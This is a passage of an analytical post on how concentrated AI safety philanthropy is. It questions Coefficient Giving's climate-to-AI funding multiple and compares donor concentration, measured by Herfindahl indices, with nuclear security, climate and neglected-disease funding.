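Coefficient Giving estimated in 2025 that the $9–15 billion given to climate work in 2023 was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies that AI safety philanthropy totaled $450–750 million. Coefficient Giving's own $168 million would be only 22–37% of that total, less than the "over half" usually cited.

The count of known funders for 2024 gives a much lower total of $240–267 million, and a share of 63–70%. Several things could explain the difference:

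- **Policy grants.** The $168 million may leave out AI policy work. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's two main grant lists came to $58 million, or 17%, more than the equivalent total. If all of that was AI policy money and the ratio was the same in 2024, its giving that year was $196 million. Its share would still be only 26–44%.
- **A wider total.** Between $183 million and $510 million of the implied total doesn't appear in the count of known funders. It could include public-interest AI, private gifts, or academic research that few people would call AI safety.
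- **A loose multiple.** Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be exactly half of the total if climate philanthropy were 27 to 45 times as large as AI safety philanthropy. The count of known funders implies a multiple of 34 to 63.
- **A different climate figure.** Foundations alone gave $4.8 billion to climate work in 2023, which is 18 to 20 times the $240–267 million. Coefficient Giving clearly attached its multiple to the larger figure, so this match may be a coincidence.

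The larger climate figure is also an odd match for a count of grants. More than half of it comes from individuals, whose giving Esmaeili and colleagues estimated at $5–11 billion using market research. AI safety totals don't include a similar estimate for thousands of unrecorded gifts. Comparing climate foundations with known AI safety funders would be fairer.

Coefficient Giving was arguing that AI safety was underfunded, and a multiple of 40 would have supported that argument better than 20, so its AI total was somewhat more likely to be deliberately generous than careless. Either way, one rounded multiple with no published list of funders is weak evidence against the "over half" estimates, and it would be a mistake to quote $450–750 million as a measured total.

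The comparison also used different years, because the 2024 climate data had not come out. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) gives $11.7–18.4 billion for 2024. If the implied AI total was right, climate giving that year was about 25 times as large. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, put the part from foundations at $6 billion, which is 22 to 25 times the total counted from known AI safety funders.

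### Why small, young fields score high

A field with few donors can't have a low Herfindahl index. With three donors, the index is at least one-third, even if they all give the same amount. Donors usually give very different amounts, which raises the index further.

The table shows how much concentration to expect from the number of donors alone. It assumes that the second-largest donor gives half as much as the largest, the third gives a third as much, and so on.

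| Number of donors | Largest donor's share | Herfindahl index | Effective number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 19% | 0.06 | 16.5 |

The pattern is the same for any number of donors, but the largest donor's share falls by more than half as the number of donors rises from 5 to 100. Good Ventures' 55% share is higher than the largest share in any row, so a shortage of donors probably explains only part of it.

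Single gifts also matter more in a small field. Musk's $10 million made up about 80% of AI safety giving in 2015 but would have been 2% of the total in 2025. Climate philanthropy was already large when Jeff Bezos became its biggest funder in 2020. *Less Than 2 Percent of Global Giving Goes to Curb Climate Change* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2021) reports that ClimateWorks' first estimate for that year, $6–10 billion, left out nearly $800 million from the Bezos Earth Fund. With that sum included, the fund gave 7–12% of the total.

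A field's size seems to affect how concentrated its funding is more than its age does. Research on HIV microbicides, which people apply to the body to prevent infection, has shrunk by over 90% since 2008. In 2023 it received $21 million from three funders. MacArthur still supplied about a third of nuclear security philanthropy more than 30 years after it began. The Gates Foundation's share of philanthropy for neglected diseases was higher in 2023 than at any time since 2015.

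A field also looks smaller when it is defined narrowly. Nuclear security is one part of peace and security philanthropy, which totalled about $240 million in 2018. Carnegie Corporation reports that the three largest funders of that wider field, including itself and MacArthur, supplied nearly 40% of the total. MacArthur alone may have supplied a larger share than that of nuclear security funding.

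One standard correction for the number of donors, *n*, rescales the Herfindahl index, *H*, so that equal donors always score 0:

(*H* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

Correcting a concentration index for the number of donors works less well for AI safety than for a market with a known list of firms, because the full list of donors isn't known. Good Ventures provides 55% of the funding, and the uncorrected index is 0.33. The corrected index is 0.26 if the field has 10 donors and 0.32 if it has 100, so finding 90 more tiny donors would make funding look more concentrated.

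A better way to allow for size is to compare fields when they had similar amounts of money.

| Philanthropic total | AI safety | Other field |
|---|---|---|
| $40–47 million | Open Philanthropy, about 75% (2019) | MacArthur, 32–45% (nuclear security, 2014–2020) |
| $0.5–0.9 billion | Good Ventures, about 55%; Coefficient Giving, 69% (2025) | Gates Foundation, 83% (neglected diseases, 2023) |
| $1.9–3.1 billion | Good Ventures, 46–57% (2026 forecast) | Bezos Earth Fund, 17% (climate, 2021) |

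At similar sizes, AI safety philanthropy looks more concentrated than nuclear security or climate, and less concentrated than neglected-disease research. The difference from climate is the most convincing, because no plausible correction to either figure would close it. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because a different guess about other donors' giving lowers AI safety's 2019 figure from 75% to 63%. That is still well above even MacArthur's own estimate of its share of nuclear security funding.
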